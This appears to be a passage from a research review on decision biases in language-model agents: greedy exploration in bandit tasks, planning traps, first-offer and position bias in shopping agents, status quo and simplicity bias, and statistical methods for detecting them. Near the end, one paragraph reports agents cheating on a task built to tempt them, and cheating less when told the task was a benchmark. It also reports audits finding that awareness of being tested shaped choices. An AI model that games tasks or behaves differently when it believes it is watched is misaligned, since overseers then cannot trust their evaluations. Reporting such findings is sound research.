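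Zhang and Coston sent each request 30 times and checked whether the code used a suitable procedure. In one version of the prompt, they gave only general background. In another, they explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions, but left the target implicit.

| Suitable code, % of responses | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
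| Six older models, background only | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Five newer models, background only | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Six older models, setting explained | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| Five newer models, setting explained | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Saving effort is an unlikely reason for the failures, because the correction can be a single line that drops the investigated children. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses to the basic prompt, the models explained that investigations affect outcomes but wrote code that didn't account for this. Nearly three quarters of those responses included a warning that the predictions didn't represent risk without an investigation.

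Training on every available row is the usual way to build a predictive model, so a preference for common practice could explain the results. Literal obedience could also explain them, because the models were told in the basic prompt to predict the recorded outcome. The high score in employment suggests that familiarity sometimes helps, since Zhang and Coston point out that the employment data are well known in research on cause and effect, where analysts routinely deal with this problem. Changing the name of the outcome in the prompt from "re-referred" to "risk if not investigated" would help separate common practice from literal obedience.

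### Experts who adopt an agent's choice

Experts often accept an agent's suggestions, so they may not overrule a poor default. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study from Anthropic, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in which each expert analyst worked with an agent that had randomly assigned preferences. Experts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting, and in 92% of the choices about outcome measures.

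Random assignment rules out the explanation that the agents favoured the better options. If each choice had two options and a coin toss determined which one the agent favoured, experts who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. A match of 86% would then mean that the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices, since 0.72 + 0.28 / 2 = 0.86.

The options in such a study may all be defensible, so following the agent isn't necessarily a mistake. Experts might resist a plainly wrong suggestion, but the child-welfare error is less obvious because the code runs, predicts the recorded outcome, and may look accurate on past records. An analyst who accepted the code could spend weeks improving a model that ranks the wrong children first.

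## Simulations of planning and decisions

In the child-welfare task, Zhang and Coston could tell suitable from unsuitable code because they knew which risk the hotline workers needed to predict. Researchers can rarely tell from an ordinary project's log how well the options an agent ignored would have worked. In a simulation, the designer sets the payoffs, so researchers know the best decision and can calculate how much worse a hasty one is.

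### Choosing among slot machines

The multi-armed bandit is a simulation named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player has a fixed number of pulls to spend on several machines, called arms. Each arm has its own average payout, which the player doesn't know at the start. Trying a new arm may reveal a better one, but it uses up a pull that could have gone to the best arm so far. The usual measure of performance is regret, the payout lost by not pulling the best arm every time:

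regret = Σ_t [μ* − μ(a_t)]

Here μ* is the best arm's average payout, and μ(a_t) is the average payout of the arm pulled at step t.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, presented the arms to language models as coloured buttons. In their sample prompt, green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow. A greedy player presses red again. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. One common version is

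score(a) = average payout of a + √(2 ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of pulls so far and N(a) is the number spent on arm a. An untried arm has an unlimited bonus, so UCB presses yellow. It also returns to arms it has neglected. After 50 pulls, an arm that averaged 0.5 over 40 pulls scores 0.94, while an arm that paid 0.1 on its only pull scores 2.90 and gets another try.

The models were three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. Each model had 50 pulls, and the results are averages over 64 bandits.

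| Gemma 2, by number of parameters | 2 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms tried out of 10, with written reasoning | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Arms tried out of 10, without it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Picks the action that its history repeats most | 96% | – | 14% |

The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls and settled on the best one they had tried. If the order in which a model tries arms is unrelated to their payouts, trying 6.5 out of 10 means missing the best arm up to 35% of the time. With 20 arms, even the larger models tried only 45% of them.

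Greedy choice did not always hurt performance, though. With 20 arms, the two larger models had less regret than UCB after 50 pulls. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short run, since UCB uses its first 20 pulls to try every arm once and has only 30 left in which to benefit. But real tasks can be short too, and an agent with time for only a few more attempts may do best to stay with something that works.

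The last row of the table shows frequency bias, the tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the prompt, even if its reward is low. Schmied and colleagues measured it by writing histories of random pulls and then repeating the final action up to 100 times. The smallest model copied the repeated action almost every time, while the largest rarely did but chose greedily instead. The researchers suspect that frequency bias comes from training models to imitate text.

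The largest model also often failed to act on its own calculations. When asked to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the scores and then act on them, it identified the arm with the highest score in 87% of cases. In those cases, it picked that arm only 21% of the time and picked the best of the arms already tried 58% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing–doing gap. Similarly, GPT-4o failed to sample from a distribution it could describe, and coding models wrote Python for projects where they had ranked other languages higher.

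Reinforcement learning with the payouts as rewards lowered regret for the two smaller models. In the smallest, the share of arms tried fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. Its frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the model copied the most frequent action in 35% of its choices, down from 70%, but it still copied that action often after many repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%.

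The most effective change was to try every arm once before letting the model choose. The largest model then came close to UCB without extra training, so it could evidently recognise a good arm once it had the information, but was weak at collecting it. Supervised training on 32,000 runs of UCB also brought the smallest model's regret down to UCB's level.

These models are small and more than two years old. Schmied and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger models but didn't test any.

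### A good first move with a bad ending

In a bandit problem, pulling one arm doesn't affect the rewards from the others. Planning is harder because an early move can determine which later moves are possible. Suppose an agent has to choose one of three roads. It scores each by how promising the first stretch looks, but the reward comes only at the end of the second.

| First move | How promising it looks | Payoff at the end |
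|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 100 |

An agent that takes the best-looking move at every step chooses A and gets nothing. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans instead of one, may not help. With room for two plans, it keeps A and B and discards C before reaching the payoff of 100. An agent that looked one stretch past each first move would find that payoff.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of these results. For any scoring rule that prefers one move to another, a designer can build a task in which always taking the top-scoring move gets no reward, while the best plan gets as large a reward as the designer likes. The same is true of beam search, however many plans it keeps, because the designer can always add further high-scoring dead ends. In some of these tasks, one step of look-ahead is enough to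 find the best plan.

Worst-case proofs can't show how often real tasks contain such traps. A designer can also defeat a short look-ahead by moving the payoff one step further away. To find evidence of how often the traps occur, Wang and colleagues used questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and made sure the part of the database supplied with each question contained a path to the answer.

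As the required chain grew longer, accuracy fell quickly for the greedy method and beam search, but more slowly for look-ahead. The first two often chose a trap at the first step. When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first move, all three methods performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all three failed. This result is better evidence than the accuracy figures because it shows that the first move caused most of the difference between the methods.

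Their remedy, FLARE, has three parts:

1. It simulates where each possible move could lead, using Monte Carlo tree search.
2. It passes the final outcomes back to the early moves, so that a dull start with a good ending gets a high value.
3. It commits to only one move, and then plans again from the new position.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with FLARE often beat GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. FLARE depends on predicting what each move leads to. This is easy when an agent is following links in a database, but an agent negotiating with a supplier would have to guess the supplier's reply.

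Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a greedy policy. Their experiment is weaker support for that claim because they built the greedy rule into the procedure. A model that writes out its reasoning can consider a later step before committing to the first one, and nothing in the proofs prevents it from choosing C. The study measures how much greedy choices hurt results, but not how often a model would make them on its own. The harm also depends on the task. In FML-bench, a greedy hill-climber did well on machine-learning tasks where small changes often helped.

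### Filling gaps with assumptions

The map in this example showed all the roads, but agents often have to plan with missing information. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two strategies for doing this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. A conservative agent plans only as far as the facts it has observed allow, then observes more before planning further. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails.

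One simulation used 100 floor plans with nine rooms each, in which the agent had to reach a coin. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. In some versions, the aggressive agent also received statistics, such as that one room is directly east of another 86% of the time. The other simulation involved moving household objects, and common sense about what people keep in which room could replace the statistics.

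Both strategies solved similar shares of the problems with Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but the conservative agents generally had far fewer failed attempts. Aggressive agents saved few calls to the language model when they guessed without the statistics. With the statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls than conservative agents, but that comparison gives them an advantage because only they received the statistics.

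The aggressive agents treated the statistics almost as facts. If a plan relies on five independent connections that each hold 86% of the time, the whole plan works only 47% of the time. An agent that treats each connection as certain will expect the plan to work, though it will fail more often than not. The statistics were accurate for these floor plans, but Huang and colleagues warn that unreliable statistics could cause more failures.

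The prompts told each agent which strategy to use, so the study doesn't show which one a model would choose. It does show that committing early can be a reasonable tradeoff in a simulated house, where a wrong turn only means one more attempt. In a real warehouse, a wrong action might damage the goods.

### Acting without looking

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, and a program that could check every action against the rules of the task. Each task came in two forms. Offline, a model read a description and returned a complete plan. Online, an agent could choose between tools that inspected the current state and tools that changed it. An action that broke the rules ended the attempt.

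The online form was never harder than the offline form, because an online agent could fetch the description, make the same plan it would have made offline and then carry it out. The agent also had enough calls to inspect the state before every action. For example, a task whose shortest solution takes ten actions had a limit of 30 calls, and 25 were enough to read the task, inspect the state before each action and submit the result.

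The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, but no combination solved more than 40% online. Agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an action that the rules didn't allow at that point.

Skipping an inspection is an error only when the agent's record of its own actions is unreliable. The tasks were fully predictable, so an agent with an accurate record wouldn't need to inspect, and offline planners had no way to. Agents might skip a needed inspection because they trust their record too much or because they favour actions that seem to make progress. The researchers didn't disclose the call limit, so the agents weren't saving calls to stay within a limit they knew.

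Systems recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. On the rest, they proposed plans or took actions that could never reach the goal. They almost never gave up too soon by calling a solvable task impossible. More elaborate prompting didn't clearly help, although the heavier methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request. Success differed more between models than between prompts or scaffolds, whereas in the studies of research agents the scaffold often mattered more.

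### Taking the first offer

An agent that shops for its user has to decide when to stop collecting offers. Suppose four restaurants quote prices for the same meal, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10 and $20. The first quote averages $15, and the lowest of the four averages $12. Waiting for all four therefore saves $3 on average, which is worthwhile if the user would pay less than $3 to avoid the extra time and trouble.

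In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which language models acted for both customers and businesses, using invented data. The customers wanted particular dishes and facilities, and the businesses included Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. They didn't know at the start which businesses could meet a request or at what price, so they had to ask.

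With ideal search results, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also had a severe first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept whichever proposal arrived first. Replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. If real shopping agents behaved this way, restaurants would have more reason to reply faster than to improve their food.

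An agent that accepts the first proposal may have stopped comparing options, or it may just favour whichever comes first. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested the effect of position by showing all the options at once. Its 3,600 hotel-booking tasks are based on 179 real hotels in New York, and every model does each task twice, with the order of the hotels reversed the second time.

Kireyev first calculates how often a model picks the hotel listed earlier. A model that responds only to the hotels themselves scores 50%, and a model that responds only to position scores 100%. If the rate falls outside the range from 15% to 85%, the benchmark doesn't estimate the model's preferences. Five of the 28 models failed this test:

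| Model | Picks the hotel listed earlier |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2% |

Without the test, one could easily mistake a model's tendency to choose the first option for a preference about hotels. If the cheaper hotel came first in most tasks, for example, the model would appear to prefer lower prices.

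Passing doesn't rule out a strong effect of position, since the highest rate among the other 23 models was 80.7%. At that rate, on tasks with two hotels, a model would switch hotels when the order changed in at least 61% of cases. Kireyev's formula for choices between two hotels therefore includes position as well:

P(choose A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + γ · (x_A − x_B))

Hotel A is the one listed first, and σ converts the total into a probability. The constant c measures any fixed preference for the hotel listed first. The function f gives the effect of price p, and γ is the set of weights on other features x, such as stars and review scores. Because each pair appears in both orders, a fixed preference for the first hotel does not change the other weights.

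Among the models that passed, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same sets of hotels. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five big hotel chains to an independent hotel with the same price and measured quality. Accounting for the neighbourhood reduced that number to seven. A model that favours familiar names would probably prefer chains, but chains may differ from independents in ways that aren't in the listings.

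All five models that failed the position test are small, but Bansal and colleagues found first-proposal bias in every model they tested, including leading ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that proposals in the simulated market arrived one after another, so agents could accept one before seeing the rest. First-proposal bias would then be mainly a form of early stopping. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

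### Keeping what is already there

A model's advice can favour the option that requires no change. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of status quo bias, a preference for existing conditions over change, in 11 models. The researchers used nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy.

The policy questions were the most carefully controlled part. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. Every version appeared once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against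 introducing the pause, but it also advised against repealing the pause when it was already policy.

Overall, the chatbots supported 70% of existing plans and 34% of new ones. ScholarPeer reports that the odds of support were on average 7.5 times as high for an existing plan. The two percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The larger figure probably comes from comparing answers within the same scenario. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models from 2026 behaved similarly.

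Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own and its adoption may be a sign that it works. A gap of 36 percentage points seems large for prompts that otherwise describe the same trade-off, but the study can't show how much of the gap is justified.

The wording of the questions could also contribute. In the wind-turbine example, a chatbot that answered "no" to every question would reject both the new policy and the repeal, and so would appear to have a perfect status quo bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models' answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no", while people's answers didn't. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Asking both whether to keep an existing policy and whether to repeal it would separate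 a preference for the status quo from a preference for saying "no".

Results for everyday purchases were mixed. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, although the researchers call this finding tentative. They recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada. In both countries, they recommended them at a lower rate than people were already buying them. One possible reason is that models learn from text written over many years, when electric cars were less common. If so, their advice would lag behind any fast-growing market.

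The study found no strong sign of status quo bias in advice on recipes or home heating. 40% of the recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. The policy result therefore isn't a good measure of how conservative chatbots are in general. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

### Simple, common or stopped early

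None of these simulations provides clear evidence that models prefer simple options. A red button is no simpler than a yellow one, and the first restaurant to reply is no simpler an option than the others. "Press the best button so far" is a simpler rule than UCB, but a simple rule can still pick a complex option.

| Behaviour | Closest description | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice among arms | early stopping | too few pulls left for exploring to pay |
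| Repeating the most frequent action | common choice, within the prompt | imitation of the prompt's pattern |
| Acting without inspecting the state | early stopping | too much trust in the agent's own record |
| Accepting the first proposal | early stopping | preference for first place |
| Booking chain hotels | common choice | unlisted differences in quality |
| Supporting existing policies | none of the three | cost of change, or a habit of saying "no" |

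The status quo doesn't necessarily fit the definition of a common choice, because a policy can be in force in one place and rare everywhere else. In the wind-turbine example, status quo bias also differs from simplicity bias, even though leaving things alone takes the least work. Once the pause is in force, the status quo is the more complicated arrangement, so a chatbot that preferred simplicity would have recommended repealing the pause.

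### From simulations to deployed agents

How far these results apply to deployed agents depends partly on how developers build them. A scaffold that requires three quotes before any payment would prevent an agent from accepting the first proposal it receives, even if the model tends to do so. Trying every option once is also easier in a bandit task, where the prompt lists all the arms, than in a real market, where an agent may not know how many suppliers exist.

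Comparisons that change a single detail should carry over from simulations to real use better than absolute rates. If reversing the order of two hotels changes which one a model books, order could easily affect its bookings on a real website too. The exact rate depends on the prompt, the number of options and how much they differ. The share of arms a model tries in a bandit task depends just as heavily on the number of arms and pulls, so a figure of 65% is little help in predicting how many suppliers an agent would contact.

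Recent models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment at Goodhart Labs, a group that tests AI agents, using a task that tempted agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

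Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, suggest the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about how the choices changed.

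Neither result directly concerns greedy choice. But a bandit problem with five coloured buttons looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one might explore more carefully than it would when booking a hotel for a customer. Simulations of this kind could therefore understate how often deployed agents stop exploring early. The older models in the bandit and planning studies were probably less affected, since newer models appear more likely to recognise tests, but those older models also least resemble the ones people use now.

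## How to detect a bias towards simple options

With realistic requests, unlike in simulations, researchers have to try the options to find out which is best, because repeating a choice isn't a bias if no better option was available. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) makes this point about code models that write Python by default, since a model has to pick one language even when many would work equally well.

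### A test in five steps

With the 200 shops as the example, a test for simplicity bias could go as follows:

1. List the valid options: last week's figure, boosted trees and a hierarchical model.
2. Rate each option's complexity and commonness separately. The number of parameters or lines of code can measure complexity, and a survey of forecasters or a collection of published solutions can measure commonness.
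3. Write briefs that make different options best. One might describe three years of sales with frequent promotions, another might describe shops with four weeks of sales, and a third might involve packs so large that a rough forecast is enough. Run all three methods on data for each brief to confirm which is best, taking costs into account.
4. Send each brief many times, even at temperature zero.
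5. Shuffle the order of any listed options, reword the briefs, and add details that shouldn't matter, such as a team name.

Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, used much of this design on 11 programming tasks. For each task, they listed several kinds of algorithm that could give correct answers. A Fibonacci function, for example, could use plain recursion or matrix exponentiation, which is much faster but easier to get wrong. They varied the context around each task and used a program to identify the algorithm from the structure of the code. The program was right for 87 of the 100 answers in a sample.

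Some of the observed changes were sensible. When the prompt asked for readable code, 89% of the programs that visited every node of a tree used recursion, the most straightforward method, but none did when the prompt said that memory was scarce. A model with a strong simplicity bias would have used recursion under both prompts.

Changing labels that shouldn't matter, such as team names and project codenames, also shifted an algorithm's share by 26 percentage points on average across five commercial models, although the median shift was zero. Some of this is probably chance, because each prompt ran only five times per model. If a model chose between two algorithms at random with equal odds, their shares would differ by at least 20 points between two sets of five runs about 75% of the time. Real models vary less than that at temperature zero, but 16.5% of the prompts still produced more than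 one kind of algorithm.

A prompt can also create the preference that the researcher wants to measure. One persona in the study was a junior developer, instructed "You prefer simple, straightforward approaches." A simple program written under that instruction is evidence that the model followed the instruction rather than evidence of a bias.

### What each measure misses

Suppose 100 runs of one brief produce 70 recommendations of boosted trees, 20 of last week's figure and 10 of a hierarchical model. The Shannon entropy is

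H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.16 bits

The maximum for three options is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Performance lost is the average gap between the chosen option and the best one:

loss = Σ_a share(a) × [error(a) − error(best)]

If the forecast errors are 11%, 15% and 10% respectively, the loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.7 percentage points. If human forecasters given the same brief split 50/30/20, the total variation distance between the model and the humans is 0.2. (The errors and the human split are invented.)

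| Measure | Value in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top option | 70% | whether the top option was the right one |
| Shannon entropy | 1.16 bits | which option is the favourite |
| First-option rate | 33% if order has no effect | any preference for an option's content |
| Performance lost | 1.7 points | a strong bias between nearly equal options |
| Distance from a reference | 0.2 | whether the reference group chooses well |

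The first-option rate is the share of runs in which the model picks the first option in a shuffled list. A high rate is as ambiguous as first-proposal bias.

Entropy requires sorting the answers into distinct options, which is hard for whole programs. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, instead used the Vendi score, which works from a table of how similar each pair of answers is:

V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

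The λ_i are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. If answers with the same method are identical and different methods have nothing in common, V equals 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. The 70/20/10 split then counts as about 2.2 methods.

Jangra and Muresan gave 24 models 1,000 programming-contest problems, with 50 attempts at each. The human solutions had an average variety score of 14.27, compared with 4.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied model. This comparison favours the humans because it compares many programmers with one model, but pooling the answers of all 24 models raised the score to only 6.69. The models also tended to favour whichever of two human approaches was more popular, with a correlation of 0.695. This is good evidence of a preference for common choices, but the study didn't test whether the popular approach was also the simpler one.

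Another model's choices are a poor substitute for human choices as a reference. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 airports as a destination. The 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama ranked the same airport as most likely for only 30% of the traveller profiles. A default found in one model may therefore be absent even from a larger model in the same family.

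The same study found that a model's top choices settled after a few repetitions, while unlikely airports kept appearing. Detecting rare recommendations takes many runs. An option that a model picks 3% of the time has a 54% chance of never appearing in 20 runs and a 5% chance of never appearing in 100.

### Comparing choices across requirements

None of these measures can reliably detect a bias from a single request. Suppose two models choose only between using last week's figure and using boosted trees. Each model receives 100 requests for which last week's figure is the best method and 100 for which boosted trees are clearly better.

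| | Picks last week's figure where it suits | Picks it where it does not | Entropy in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.29 and 0.72 bits |
| Model B | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.29 and 0.72 bits |

The evidence of bias is that Model A chose an unsuitable method 80 times. Entropy alone would not reveal this, because Model B has the same entropy as Model A in both cases but usually switches to the better method. Entropy is also lowest where both models are nearly always right, so low entropy alone does not indicate bias.

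Model A chose something too simple in 80 runs and something too complex in 5, whereas a model choosing at random would make about 50 errors of each kind. To rule out a preference for common methods as the cause, the researcher should repeat the test with a pair in which the simpler method is less common.

These counts need confidence intervals. The textbook 95% interval for a share p̂ is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with n = 100, this interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to nothing when all the runs agree. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

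[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This formula puts Model A's true rate between 89% and 98% when the method is suitable and between 71% and 87% when it isn't. A related calculation puts the difference between the two rates at 6 to 24 points. Model A's choices therefore depend on the requirements, but far too weakly. For the 70/20/10 split, the top option's share is between 60% and 78%.

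The formula assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of the same wording are not independent. In the audit of Claude Code, three answers to an identical request agreed 93% of the time. If m is the number of runs per wording and ρ the correlation between them, n runs are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five wordings, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.9, 100 runs are worth only about 5.5. Sending 100 different wordings once each would be much more informative. For small samples of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the usual correction for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave accurate ones.

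### Who judges quality

A researcher can find the best forecasting method by testing each one on sales figures that weren't used to fit it. For code, a researcher can time the program, or undo parts of a patch and rerun the tests to find unneeded code. A report or design usually needs a judge, who may have a bias of their own.

*BiasScope* looks for biases in language models that act as judges by comparing two answers. A second model rewrites the wrong answer to add one feature, such as novelty or extra detail, while trying to keep it wrong. If the judge then makes more mistakes, *BiasScope* counts the feature as one of that judge's biases. It found 48 biases in the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, including biases towards simplification, complexity, novelty and elaboration. In a separate run, Mistral-7B also showed biases towards both simpler and more complex answers.

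These lists are weak evidence about any single bias because a bias is listed even if it raises the error rate only slightly. One of Qwen3-8B's listed biases raised its error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620, while rewriting an answer to be more elaborate raised it to 46.8%. Length may explain much of the overall effect. In another test, rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting them back to roughly their original length lowered it to 27.9%. The cuts may also have removed some of the added features.

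Human judges have different leanings from language models. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a site where people submit their own data and choose between two anonymous analyses. Three language models then judged 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the human choice about two thirds of the time.

| Analysis with more of each feature | Chosen by humans | Chosen by model judges, average |
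|---|---|---|
| Figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

In 37 pairs, the model judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Humans chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges did so in 68% to 78%. With so few pairs, the human rate could be from 26% to 57%. The comparison also favours the judges, because they decided which report was more correct.

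Both groups usually preferred the analysis that took longer to run. Longer analyses may well have been better, but this preference could lead either group to mark down a simple analysis that was good enough. A researcher could check a judge for this bias by presenting pairs of equally accurate analyses, one plain and one elaborate, in both orders. An unbiased judge should choose each kind about half the time.

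Asking a model grader narrow questions is safer than asking for its overall preference. In their study of prediction targets, Zhang and Coston used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether code followed one of three accepted procedures. Its verdict matched a study author's on 104 of 105 sampled answers from newer models.

### Inability or preference

A model that keeps choosing a simple method may be unable to produce a better one. The most direct check is to ask for the better method by name and test the result. In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare task, the six older models never wrote suitable code when given only background information, but they did so 99% of the time when told which children to train on. Their earlier failures were therefore not caused by an inability to write the code.

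The results from intermediate prompts suggest that most of the difficulty was in recognising what to estimate. The models succeeded only about half the time when the prompt explained the setting in plain language, but 93% of the time when it stated the target in mathematical notation and the necessary assumption, without giving the procedure. Following the procedure when it was named didn't show that the models understood its limits. Across all three subject areas, only 2.4% of the older models' suitable answers to the prompt that named the procedure mentioned any assumption behind it.

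Narula and colleagues named the algorithm in their prompts for 120 runs with three commercial models. Every program passed its tests, and 118 used the requested algorithm, counting different names for the same method as a match. GPT-5 had failed all five runs of the Fibonacci task when the prompt gave it the role of a computer science professor, and four of those programs attempted matrix exponentiation. When the prompt asked for matrix exponentiation by name, all five programs used it and passed. Failure under a vague hint is therefore poor evidence that a model can't implement an algorithm.

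Jangra and Muresan got a more mixed result on contest problems with three open models. Naming the approach that a model usually avoided raised its use from 15.4% to 34.7%, while naming the usual approach raised its use only from 91.5% to 93.8%. Preference therefore explained some of the original gap, but the models still often failed to produce the less familiar approach. The names were broad labels such as "bitmasking", which may not have been enough to guide a solution.

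Repeatedly asking a model for a different solution can reveal abilities that naming the approaches does not. On problems where two human solutions used different general approaches, Gemma-4-31B covered both in 46.6% of cases when given their labels, and in 60.8% when asked repeatedly for a solution unlike its previous ones.

Asking only for a desired property is a harder test. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) includes tasks in which a model must solve a programming problem within a stated rate of growth in time or memory. The best scores on these tasks were 6.5% and 5.6%. The models tested are now well out of date. A low score could mean that a model couldn't find a suitable algorithm or couldn't implement one, and naming the algorithm in a second prompt would distinguish the two.

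## Trials of ways to reduce the bias

Naming the better algorithm in the prompt is an easy remedy, but the user has to know which algorithm is better. Researchers have mostly tried remedies for users who don't know. Some of these remedies get more varied answers from a model, some give it outside information or advice, and some change its training.

### More drafts need a reliable test

Suppose a hierarchical model is the best forecasting method for a group of new shops, and a language model recommends it only 10% of the time. The chance that five independent drafts include it at least once is

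1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

What the user gains from this depends on how they choose among the drafts.

| How the user picks one of five drafts | Chance of ending up with the hierarchical model |
|---|---|
| At random | 10% |
| Whichever method appears in three or more drafts | 0.9% |
| A test that finds it half the time when it is there | 20% |
| A test that always finds it when it is there | 41% |

Without a test to choose between them, extra drafts are useless, and taking the majority answer is worse than asking once. A forecaster can compare the drafts' errors on held-back sales data, but a shop with only four weeks of data can hold back very little, so the test is least reliable when the model's default choice is most likely to be wrong.

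Repeated answers to one request tend to be similar, so the real chance is usually below 41%. Remedies that increase variety can raise this chance, but they don't improve the test. They are enough on their own only where variety is the aim, as in brainstorming or simulating a survey.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for a set of answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the narrowing they attribute to typicality bias. They tell the model to give five possible answers, sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. In another version, they ask only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

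They reason that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, the probabilities averaged over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. When they asked for a state directly, the model kept naming California and Texas.

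For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. Verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct requests. People who rated pairs of answers also noticed a difference:

| Rated variety, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
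| Several answers, no probabilities | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

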